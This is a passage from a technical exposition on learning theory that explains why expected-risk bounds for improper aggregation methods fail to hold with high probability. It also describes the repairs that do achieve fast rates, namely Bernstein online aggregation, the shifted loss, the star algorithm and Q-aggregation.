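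Two obvious ways around this fail. One is to add a constant that makes the excess risk non-negative before applying Markov's inequality. In the two-predictor example, the excess risk is never below −0.9801. Adding 0.9801 and using the bound of 0.00055 on the expectation shows only that the excess risk reaches 0.04 on at most 96% of samples. The other is to apply Markov's inequality to the positive part of the excess risk, which counts negative values as zero. This is valid, but in the same example the average of the positive part is of order n^(−3/4) rather than 1/n.

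The failure of Markov's inequality also affects confidence boosting, a standard way to turn a bound on expected risk into a high-probability bound. The learner trains M predictors on separate parts of the sample and uses further examples to choose or combine them. If the excess risk cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that each predictor's excess risk exceeds e times the bound on its expected value with probability at most 1/e. Since the parts are independent, this happens to all M predictors with probability at most exp(−M), which is about 0.25% for six predictors.

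For an improper learner, the probability that a single predictor is bad may be close to 1. In the example with 99% bad samples, six independent runs all produce bad predictors with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. In that case, testing them on further examples identifies the best of the six, but it is still worse than the best function in the class.

### The error in the logistic regression bound

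Foster and colleagues relied on confidence boosting in 2018 for the batch version of their logistic regression result. Converting their regret bound gives an expected excess risk of order d ln(Bn)/n, and they claimed a high-probability bound of about the same order, with extra factors that depend on ln(1/δ) and ln n. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the first half of the sample into M blocks, where M is about ln(2/δ). Run the online learner on each block and keep its predictor from a randomly chosen round.
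2. Mix each of these M predictors with a small amount of the uniform forecast, so that no label has a probability near zero and the logarithmic loss stays bounded.
3. Run exponential weights over all possible mixtures of the M predictors on the second half of the sample, and use the average of the resulting weights.

The last step does have a high-probability guarantee. The mixtures of M fixed predictors form a convex class and the learner stays inside it, so Mehta's theorem from the previous section applies. It ensures that the final predictor is nearly as good as the best of the M, but a guarantee against the best logistic predictor also requires at least one of the M to be nearly as good as that predictor.

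Foster and colleagues derived this second requirement by applying Markov's inequality to the excess risk on each block. But an average of logistic predictors is generally not a logistic predictor, so it can have a lower risk than the best logistic predictor. Its excess risk can then be negative, so the inequality does not apply.

In *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019), Mourtada and Gaïffas pointed out the mistake while discussing the limits of their own results. The mistake does not affect the regret or expected risk bounds, but van der Hoeven and colleagues note that it reopened the question of whether any online-to-batch conversion could give the claimed dependence on B with high probability. They answered the question in 2023 with [a modified loss](#).

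Mourtada and Gaïffas's own method also has a guarantee only in expectation, even though it does not use regret. To predict the label of a new input, it fits two logistic regressions, one with the input added to the sample under label 1 and the other with it added under label −1. The simplest version takes the probability each fit assigns to its added label and rescales the two to sum to 1. If the inputs have length at most 1, a version with a penalty on large coefficients has an expected excess risk of at most (ed + B²)/n. For d = B = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.013. The resulting predictor is not logistic, so its excess risk can also be negative.

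Linear regression has the same difficulty. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, averaged over the rounds, has an expected excess risk of order d/n up to a logarithmic factor. But van der Hoeven and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy that, for some distributions, the forecaster's excess risk stays above a constant with constant probability. Confidence boosting cannot fix this, because the forecaster is improper.

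### Exponential weights without averaging over rounds

The progressive mixture fails only if the wrong predictor leads for nearly the whole run. Exponential weights computed once from the whole sample depend only on each predictor's total loss, so they fail more often. Høgsgaard and colleagues proved in 2026 that these weights achieve the fast rate in expectation for temperatures (1/η) of at least 16 when the labels are −1 and 1.

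At temperature 16, the better predictor's share in the two-predictor example is 1/(1 + exp(−S/4)), where S is now the final number of 1s minus the number of −1s. The excess risk is positive if this share is below γ = 0.01, which happens when the −1s outnumber the 1s by at least 20. For n = 10,000, this happens on about 12% of samples, and the excess risk is above 0.03 on 11%. As n grows with γ = 1/√n, the proportion of bad samples approaches 16% rather than zero. This limit is the probability that the worse predictor finishes with the smaller total loss.

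The expected excess risk in this example is still about −0.03. On about 9% of samples, the two label counts end within 18 of each other, and the prediction is then far enough from both −1 and 1 to beat both predictors. An exact tie gives an excess risk of −0.98. At a higher temperature, the prediction beats both predictors over a wider range of final differences, which lowers the expected excess risk further. But as long as the temperature is not too high, most of the samples on which the wrong predictor wins by a clear margin remain bad.

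The example also suggests the temperatures at which the method fails. On a typical bad sample, −1 appears about √n more times than +1, so the wrong predictor's weight is exp(4√n/temperature) times the other's. The excess risk is positive if this ratio exceeds roughly √n, which happens when the temperature is below about 8√n/ln n. Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson proved a result of this kind in 2013. As Høgsgaard and colleagues summarize it, the method fails to achieve the rate ln N/n with constant probability at every temperature up to k√n/ln n, for some constant k.

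Above that range the weights are too even, which causes a different failure. Høgsgaard and colleagues use the earlier example in which the outcome is always 0 and N − 1 slightly inferior functions together keep half the weight. The excess risk there is temperature × ln(N − 1)/(4n). With a temperature of k√n/ln n and N − 1 = n^(1/k), this is

1/(4√n).

At higher temperatures, a smaller class is enough to produce the same excess risk. Since the outcome never varies, every sample is the same and the excess risk reaches this level on all of them. The best possible rate for a class of this size is of order ln n/n, which is much smaller than this excess risk when n is large. Together, the two results cover every temperature, so no choice of temperature gives unaveraged exponential weights the fast rate with high probability.

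## Which changes restore the fast rate with high probability?

Several modified methods have an excess risk of order ln(N/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. All of them account for how much the predictors in a mixture disagree. An online learner can penalize each expert for fluctuations in its relative loss, or evaluate the expert's loss at the midpoint between its prediction and the learner's own. A batch learner can mix only a few functions, or add a penalty for disagreement to the empirical risk.

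### How disagreement pays for sampling error

Let a mixture give function fᵢ the share qᵢ, and let f_q(x) = Σ qᵢfᵢ(x) be its prediction. Under the square loss,

R(f_q) = Σ qᵢR(fᵢ) − E[Σ qᵢ(fᵢ(x) − f_q(x))²].

Under squared loss, the mixture's risk is the average risk of its members minus their average variance. This follows from writing fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f_q) + (f_q − y), squaring, and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the deviations fᵢ − f_q average to zero. On day 1 of the rain example, the forecasts 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0 had an average loss of 0.137 and a variance of 0.047, so their mean had a loss of 0.09. For a ν-strongly convex loss, *Optimal Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Lecué and Rigollet, 2014) proves that the mixture's risk is below the average risk by at least ν/2 times the variance.

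This gain can offset sampling error. Take two functions f and g with values in [0, 1], and let D be the expected value of (f(x) − g(x))². Their losses on one example differ by at most 2|f(x) − g(x)|, so over n examples the difference between their average losses has a standard deviation of at most 2√(D/n). A learner that picks the wrong function by chance typically loses about that much. An equal mixture has a risk D/4 below the average of the two risks. This gain is larger than 2√(D/n) when D is above 64/n, and otherwise the error is at most 16/n. A learner therefore loses only order 1/n if it mixes functions that are far apart and have similar average losses on the sample.

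The progressive mixture rule does not always do this. On the bad samples of the previous section, it puts nearly all its weight on one predictor, so the variance is almost zero and there is no gain.

### Bernstein online aggregation

Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, gave the first online method whose averaged predictor has the fast rate with high probability. Let dᵢₜ be expert i's loss in round t minus the average loss of all the experts, weighted by their current shares. Ordinary exponential weights multiply the expert's weight by exp(−ηdᵢₜ), apart from a factor common to all experts. Bernstein online aggregation multiplies it by

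exp(−ηdᵢₜ − η²dᵢₜ²).

The squared term penalises an expert whose loss differs from the average in either direction. Suppose η = 0.1 and an expert is alternately 0.5 better and 0.5 worse than the average. After 1,000 rounds its total loss equals the average total, but the squared terms have multiplied its weight by exp(−2.5), about 0.08.

The regret bound follows from one inequality, which holds for every u ≤ ½:

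exp(−u − u²) ≤ 1 − u.

Set u = ηdᵢₜ, with η small enough that u never exceeds ½. The weighted average of dᵢₜ over the experts is zero, so the weighted average of the right-hand side is 1, and the total weight cannot rise. If each expert starts with weight 1/N, no expert's weight ever exceeds 1. Taking logarithms gives, for every expert i,

−Σ dᵢₜ ≤ ln N/η + η Σ dᵢₜ².

Wintenberger then applies the same inequality to the randomness of the data. Let Eₜ[dᵢₜ] be the expected value of dᵢₜ given the earlier examples. This time set u = −ηdᵢₜ, with η small enough that u again never exceeds ½. Given the earlier examples, the expected value of exp(ηdᵢₜ − η²dᵢₜ²) is then at most 1 + ηEₜ[dᵢₜ], which is at most exp(ηEₜ[dᵢₜ]). Multiplying over the rounds and using Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

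−Σ Eₜ[dᵢₜ] ≤ −Σ dᵢₜ + η Σ dᵢₜ² + ln(1/δ)/η.

The price of moving from the sample to the distribution is again η Σ dᵢₜ². The algorithm charges each expert for this cost in advance, through its weight. Together, the two bounds give

−Σ Eₜ[dᵢₜ] ≤ 2η Σ dᵢₜ² + (ln N + ln(1/δ))/η.

The remaining task is to cancel the sum of squares, which requires curvature. For a convex loss, Wintenberger replaces each expert's loss with its linear approximation at the learner's prediction pₜ. Under the square loss this makes dᵢₜ = 2(pₜ − yₜ)(fᵢₜ − pₜ), whose weighted average is still zero. The learner's true excess loss over expert i is then

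−dᵢₜ − (fᵢₜ − pₜ)².

On [0, 1], dᵢₜ² is at most 4(fᵢₜ − pₜ)², so for small η the negative term outweighs the squares. The cancellation is not exact, because one sum involves the sample and the other involves expected values, and a further concentration argument deals with the difference. For Lipschitz and strongly convex losses, Wintenberger proves that the averaged predictor has an excess risk of at most

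(2 ln N + 3 ln(1/δ))/(η(n + 1))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The permitted η is a constant that depends on the loss.

A second version does not require knowing the range of the losses in advance. It gives each expert its own learning rate, which falls as that expert's squared terms accumulate, and its bound is larger by a factor of order ln ln n. The step from losses to conditional expected losses also works for dependent data, since it uses only expectations given the past. Independence is required only to bound the risk of a single final predictor.

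### The shifted loss

Van der Hoeven and colleagues leave the online algorithm alone and change the loss it receives. In round t, the shifted loss of a candidate f is

ℓ((f(xₜ) + pₜ)/2, yₜ),

where pₜ is the learner's own prediction. There is no circularity, because the learner computes pₜ from earlier rounds and needs the shifted losses only after it has seen yₜ. The learner's own shifted loss is its ordinary loss, since the midpoint between pₜ and pₜ is pₜ.

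Let Rₛ be a bound on the learner's regret under the shifted losses against g, the best member of the class. Suppose the loss is α-exp-concave and the learner's loss never differs from that of any member of the class by more than m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the learner's predictors satisfies

excess risk ≤ (2Rₛ + 2γ ln(1/δ))/n, where γ = 4 max(m, 1/α).

The learner need not belong to the class, and the class need not be convex.

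**A gain at the midpoint.** For one outcome, let a and b be the losses of two predictions and c the loss of their midpoint. Convexity gives c ≤ (a + b)/2. Exp-concavity gives the stronger bound

c ≤ (a + b)/2 − (a − b)²/(4γ).

To prove it, write h(p) for the loss of prediction p, and let z be the loss of some fixed prediction. The function h − (h − z)²/γ has second derivative

h″ × (1 − 2(h − z)/γ) − 2(h′)²/γ.

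For a twice-differentiable loss, exp-concavity means that α(h′)² ≤ h″, so this is at least h″ × (1 − 2m/γ − 2/(αγ)). Both fractions are at most ½, so the function is convex. Comparing its value at the midpoint with its average at the two ends gives

c ≤ (a + b)/2 − (a − z)²/(2γ) − (b − z)²/(2γ) + (c − z)²/γ.

Suppose b is the smaller of the two losses. If c > b, we choose z = b. By convexity, c − b is at most (a − b)/2, so the last term cancels at most half of the reduction from the first square. If c ≤ b, we choose z = c. The last term is then zero, and the first square is at least (a − b)²/(2γ), which is more than enough.

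**From the shifted regret to the ordinary one.** Now let a be the learner's loss in round t and b the loss of g. Rearranging the midpoint bound gives

a − b ≤ 2(a − c) − (a − b)²/(2γ).

Here a − b is the excess loss Zₜ, and a − c is the learner's shifted regret in that round. Adding up the rounds,

Σ Zₜ ≤ 2Rₛ − Σ Zₜ²/(2γ).

**Cancelling the noise.** Let rₜ be the expected value of Zₜ given the earlier examples, which is the excess risk of the learner's predictor in round t. Van der Hoeven and colleagues control the gap between rₜ and Zₜ with a form of Freedman's inequality. The inequality behind Wintenberger's method gives the same constants more directly. Setting u = Zₜ/(2γ), which is at most 1/8, and repeating the argument above shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

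Σ rₜ ≤ Σ Zₜ + Σ Zₜ²/(2γ) + 2γ ln(1/δ).

The variance of the data contributes a positive sum of squares, and the curvature of the loss contributes an equal negative one. The two cancel, leaving Σ rₜ ≤ 2Rₛ + 2γ ln(1/δ). Applying Jensen's inequality and dividing by n completes the proof.

The effect is easy to see with the two constant predictors 1 and −1 of the previous section, where the label is 1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise. Under ordinary exponential weights, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights moves by 4α × label in each round. This is a random walk, and it can stay on the wrong side for the whole run. Under the shifted loss, the logarithm moves by

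α × (2 × label − pₜ).

When pₜ is near −1, a label of 1 moves it up by about 3α and a label of −1 moves it down by only about α, so the prediction tends to return towards the middle. Adding up these movements shows that the average prediction is almost exactly twice the mean of the labels. If 10,000 rounds contain 100 more labels of −1 than of 1, the learner outputs about −0.02, whatever the order of the labels, and its excess risk is about −0.98. The progressive mixture's excess risk on its worst samples was 0.04.

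### What the shifted loss gives

**Finite classes.** The shifted loss is also α-exp-concave in the candidate's prediction, so exponential weights with learning rate α have a shifted regret of at most ln N/α. The excess risk is therefore at most

((2/α) ln N + 8 max(1/α, m) ln(1/δ))/n.

For the square loss on [0, 1], this is (4 ln N + 16 ln(1/δ))/n. With N = 100 and δ = 0.01, it compares with the bound for the progressive mixture as follows:

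| Sample size n | Progressive mixture, Azuma–Hoeffding | Shifted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.0092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.000092 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00000092 |

**Logistic regression.** The logarithmic loss is unbounded, so no finite m exists. Van der Hoeven and colleagues mix every forecast with a share d/n of the forecast ½, which limits loss differences to ln(2n/d) and adds at most 2d/n to the risk. They then run exponential weights on the shifted losses with a Gaussian prior. For inputs of length at most 1 and θ of length at most B, their proof gives an excess risk of at most

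(d(3 + ln(2 + B²n/(4d²))) + 8 ln(2n/d) ln(1/δ))/n.

With d = B = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.039, compared with 0.005 for the earlier bound on the expected excess risk. It depends on B only through a logarithm. Foster and colleagues claimed such a bound in 2018, but their proof was incorrect. A batch method by Suhas Vijaykumar had a weaker bound, with an extra factor of ln n, and probably has no polynomial-time implementation. The online method can run in polynomial time if a uniform prior replaces the Gaussian one, although it uses the slow sampler that Foster and colleagues described.

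**Density estimation.** The same argument covers any model that assigns probabilities or densities to outcomes, if the learner mixes in a suitable reference forecast. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the reference is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at the smallest and largest possible predictions, and the bound has the same order as for logistic regression. Mourtada and Gaïffas had earlier proved a slightly better bound in expectation and asked whether a bound could also hold with high probability.

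The earlier method for estimating a distribution on d points also uses the shifted loss as its modified loss. Its bound was (22d + 28 ln n ln(1/δ))/n, while the best previous high-probability bound, for Laplace's rule, was of order (d + √(d ln⁵(1/δ)))/n. With d = 100, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms that depend on δ are about 190 for this method and 7,100 for Laplace's rule, before constants and division by n.

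**Linear regression.** If outcomes lie between −Y and Y, the learner can clip each expert's prediction to that range before averaging. With a Gaussian prior, the excess risk is at most

(8Y²d(1 + ln(2 + B²n/(4Y²d²))) + 64Y² ln(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, Y = B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.064. Computing the average over all θ is expensive, so van der Hoeven and colleagues also adapt the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster. The shifted square loss of θ is

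(½θ·xₜ − (yₜ − ½pₜ))²,

which is an ordinary square loss with the input halved and half the learner's prediction subtracted from the outcome. The learner can therefore run the usual forecaster on these altered examples and clip its predictions. Over the whole sample, this takes on the order of d²n operations.

Without the change, the forecaster can have constant excess risk with constant probability. The drawback of the change is that the ln(1/δ) term in the bound grows like B². Raising B from 1 to 100 in the example increases the first method's bound to only 0.14 but makes the fast method's bound useless. The fast method still improves on least squares restricted to θ of length at most B. For some distributions with B of order √d, restricted least squares has expected excess risk of order d^(3/2)/n, whereas the fast method's bound is of order d/n, up to logarithms.

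The conversion cannot give a better rate than the regret bound it starts from, so Liautaud and colleagues do not use it for the rough functions discussed earlier. Their direct analysis requires a negative quadratic term only on average over the noise, a weaker condition than exp-concavity. They also cap unusually large gradients because the outcomes have unbounded noise.

### The star algorithm

Audibert published a batch repair in 2007, together with the proof that progressive mixtures fail. The star algorithm minimises empirical risk twice:

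1. Find the function ĝ in the class with the smallest average loss on the sample.
2. Among all mixtures λĝ + (1 − λ)f, with f in the class and λ between 0 and 1, output the one with the smallest average loss on the same sample.

The mixtures form line segments from ĝ to every other function, like the points of a star. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most C ln(N/δ)/n for some constant C. The algorithm has no learning rate to tune and does not take δ as an input.

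In the example with constant predictors 1 and −1, the star is the interval between them, so the algorithm outputs the mean of the labels. If the label −1 appears 100 more times than the label 1 in 10,000 examples, the first step chooses the predictor −1, whose excess risk is 0.04. The second step then moves the prediction to −0.01, whose excess risk is about −0.98.

Kanade and colleagues identify the general property behind this. They say that a learner meets the offset condition if its output f̂ satisfies

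(average loss of f̂) − (average loss of g) ≤ −k × (average squared distance between f̂ and g) + ε,

where all the averages are over the sample, g is the function with the smallest risk, k > 0 is a constant and ε is a small allowance for error. The star algorithm satisfies this on every sample with ε = 0. If its output is far from g, it must have a clearly smaller loss on the sample. The negative term then absorbs the sampling error, which also grows with the distance.

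The offset condition restricts only the learner, so a designer can choose a method that meets it, whereas the Bernstein condition of the earlier analysis restricts the class and the distribution.

The second step cannot search all mixtures of the N functions without giving the learner many more ways to fit noise, even though doing so would improve the geometry. Kanade and colleagues bound the error from searching combinations of at most k functions by order (k/n) ln(eN/k). Each mixture in the star contains two functions, and the comparison with g adds a third, so k = 3. For N = 1,000, k ln(eN/k) is then about 20, compared with 1,000 for a search over all mixtures, where k = N.

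### Midpoints and pruning

The midpoint estimator replaces the second search with a choice among at most N candidates. It also starts from ĝ, then discards every function whose average loss is too far above that of ĝ. The permitted gap for a function f is a constant times

√(D ln(2N/δ)/n) + b ln(2N/δ)/n,

where D is the average squared distance between f and ĝ on the sample and b bounds the size of all predictions and outcomes. Functions further from ĝ get a wider allowance because luck can affect the comparison more. Among the remaining functions, the learner picks the f for which (ĝ + f)/2 has the smallest average loss, and outputs that midpoint.

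*On aggregation for heavy-tailed classes* (2015) uses midpoints when predictions can occasionally be extremely large. Because a plain average of squared distances is then unreliable, the method splits the sample into blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of these averages.

Lecué and Mendelson's 2009 pruning method also discards functions with clearly higher losses, but it then minimises empirical risk over all mixtures of those that remain. Mehta combines this idea with exponential weights. Mehta's method uses the data to choose a small subset of the functions, then runs a learner for exp-concave losses over the mixtures of that subset. These mixtures form a convex class, so the fast rate for proper learners applies, and the bound does not depend explicitly on how steep the loss is.

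### Q-aggregation

Q-aggregation searches all mixtures but changes the quantity it minimises. Write R̂ for the average loss on the sample. Lecué and Rigollet choose the shares q that minimise

(1 − ν) R̂(f_q) + ν Σ qᵢR̂(fᵢ) + (β/n) Σ qᵢ ln(1/πᵢ),

where ν is between 0 and 1, β is a temperature and πᵢ is the prior probability of function i. At ν = 0 with equal priors, this is empirical risk minimisation over all mixtures. At ν = 1 it is empirical risk minimisation over the original functions, because a weighted average of losses is smallest when all the weight is on the best one.

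The variance identity also holds for averages over the sample. With the square loss, ν = ½ and equal priors, the first two terms are therefore equal to

R̂(f_q) + ½ × (average variance of the predictions on the sample),

and the third is a constant. The learner credits a mixture with only half of the gain from disagreement and keeps the other half in reserve against sampling error. In the example with two constant predictors, Q-aggregation outputs exactly twice the mean of the labels, which is almost the same as the prediction from the shifted loss.

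For Lipschitz and strongly convex losses and a sufficiently large β, Lecué and Rigollet prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the mixture is at most

min over i of [R(fᵢ) + (β/n) ln(1/πᵢ)] + 2β ln(1/δ)/n.

The last term disappears in expectation. The bound is tighter for functions with a high prior probability, and the star algorithm does not allow such weighting. With equal priors, the learner can compute the shares without β.

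The proof's constants are large. For the square loss on [0, 1] with ν = ½, β must exceed 80. When N = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this gives a bound of about 0.11, compared with 0.0092 for the shifted loss. The objective is convex, and simple greedy algorithms can minimise it by adding one function at a time. With fixed inputs and equal priors, stopping such an algorithm after two steps gives the star algorithm.

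### How the methods compare

*Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard et al.) compares nine methods for finite classes under the square loss. The first three columns below show whether a method reaches the best possible uniform rate in expectation, at one confidence level δ that the learner knows in advance, and at all levels at once with the same predictor, respectively. The last column shows whether the expected excess risk shrinks exponentially when the distribution stays fixed.

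| Method | In expectation | At one chosen level | At all levels | Universally exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | no | no | no | yes |
| Exponential weights, not averaged over rounds | yes | no | no | yes |
| Pruning, then all mixtures | unknown | yes | no | yes |
| Midpoint estimator | unknown | yes | no | yes |
| Progressive mixture | yes | no | no | no |
| Bernstein online aggregation | yes | yes | yes | no |
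| Shifted loss | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Star algorithm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Q-aggregation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first "yes" for unaveraged exponential weights comes from the July 2026 theorem of Høgsgaard and colleagues, which requires a sufficiently high temperature.

Pruning methods fail at confidence levels other than the one they were built for. A threshold chosen for δ = 0.01 may discard the best function on a small fraction of samples. If only one worse function remains, the learner outputs it, and its excess risk can be of order 1/√n. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that, for each large enough n, there is a distribution for which a threshold of 1/√n gives excess risk of at least 1/(2√n) on at least 2% of samples. A method that is optimal at all confidence levels would keep the excess risk at order 1/n on half of those samples.

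The two entries are unknown because a bound at one confidence level gives little information about the samples on which it fails. Losses are at most 1, so running either method with δ = 1/n gives an expected excess risk of order ln(Nn)/n. Nobody has shown whether the extra ln n is necessary.

The three averaging methods in the table lack exponential universal rates because their first predictions always stay in the average. The star algorithm lacks them for a different reason. Suppose that x and y are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One function always predicts ½ and has a risk of ¼, and the other predicts x and has a risk of ½. Let Z be the fraction of examples with y = x minus the fraction with y ≠ x. Z is positive by chance on about half of all samples, and the star algorithm then gives the worse function a weight of exactly Z. Its excess risk on those samples is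 Z²/4, so its expected excess risk is 1/(8n), even though a few hundred examples make it obvious which function is better.

Q-aggregation with ν = ½ avoids this. If λ is the share of the inferior function, its objective in this example is

¼ + λ²/8 + λ(1/8 − Z/2).

The term λ/8 comes mostly from the variance penalty, and it penalizes even a small share. If Z is at most ¼, the best choice is λ = 0, and the learner outputs exactly the better function. By Hoeffding's inequality, Z exceeds ¼ with probability at most exp(−n/32), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for n = 1,000.

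Høgsgaard and colleagues extend this argument to every finite class by analyzing the objective with true risks in place of sample averages. In some problems, a mixture brings this objective below the best function's risk, and Q-aggregation then finds a mixture with lower risk than that function on all but an exponentially small fraction of samples. In the other problems, moving weight away from the best function either raises the objective at a fixed rate, as in the example, or does not increase the risk. In both cases, the probability of a positive excess risk shrinks exponentially.

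This last guarantee requires equal priors and no entropy term. If the objective also contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shares from the prior, every function keeps some weight, so the excess risk can remain positive on every sample, although it still shrinks exponentially. Discarding the predictors from the first half of the run removes the obstacle to an exponential rate for Bernstein online aggregation and the shifted loss, but Høgsgaard and colleagues leave open whether such versions can meet both standards.
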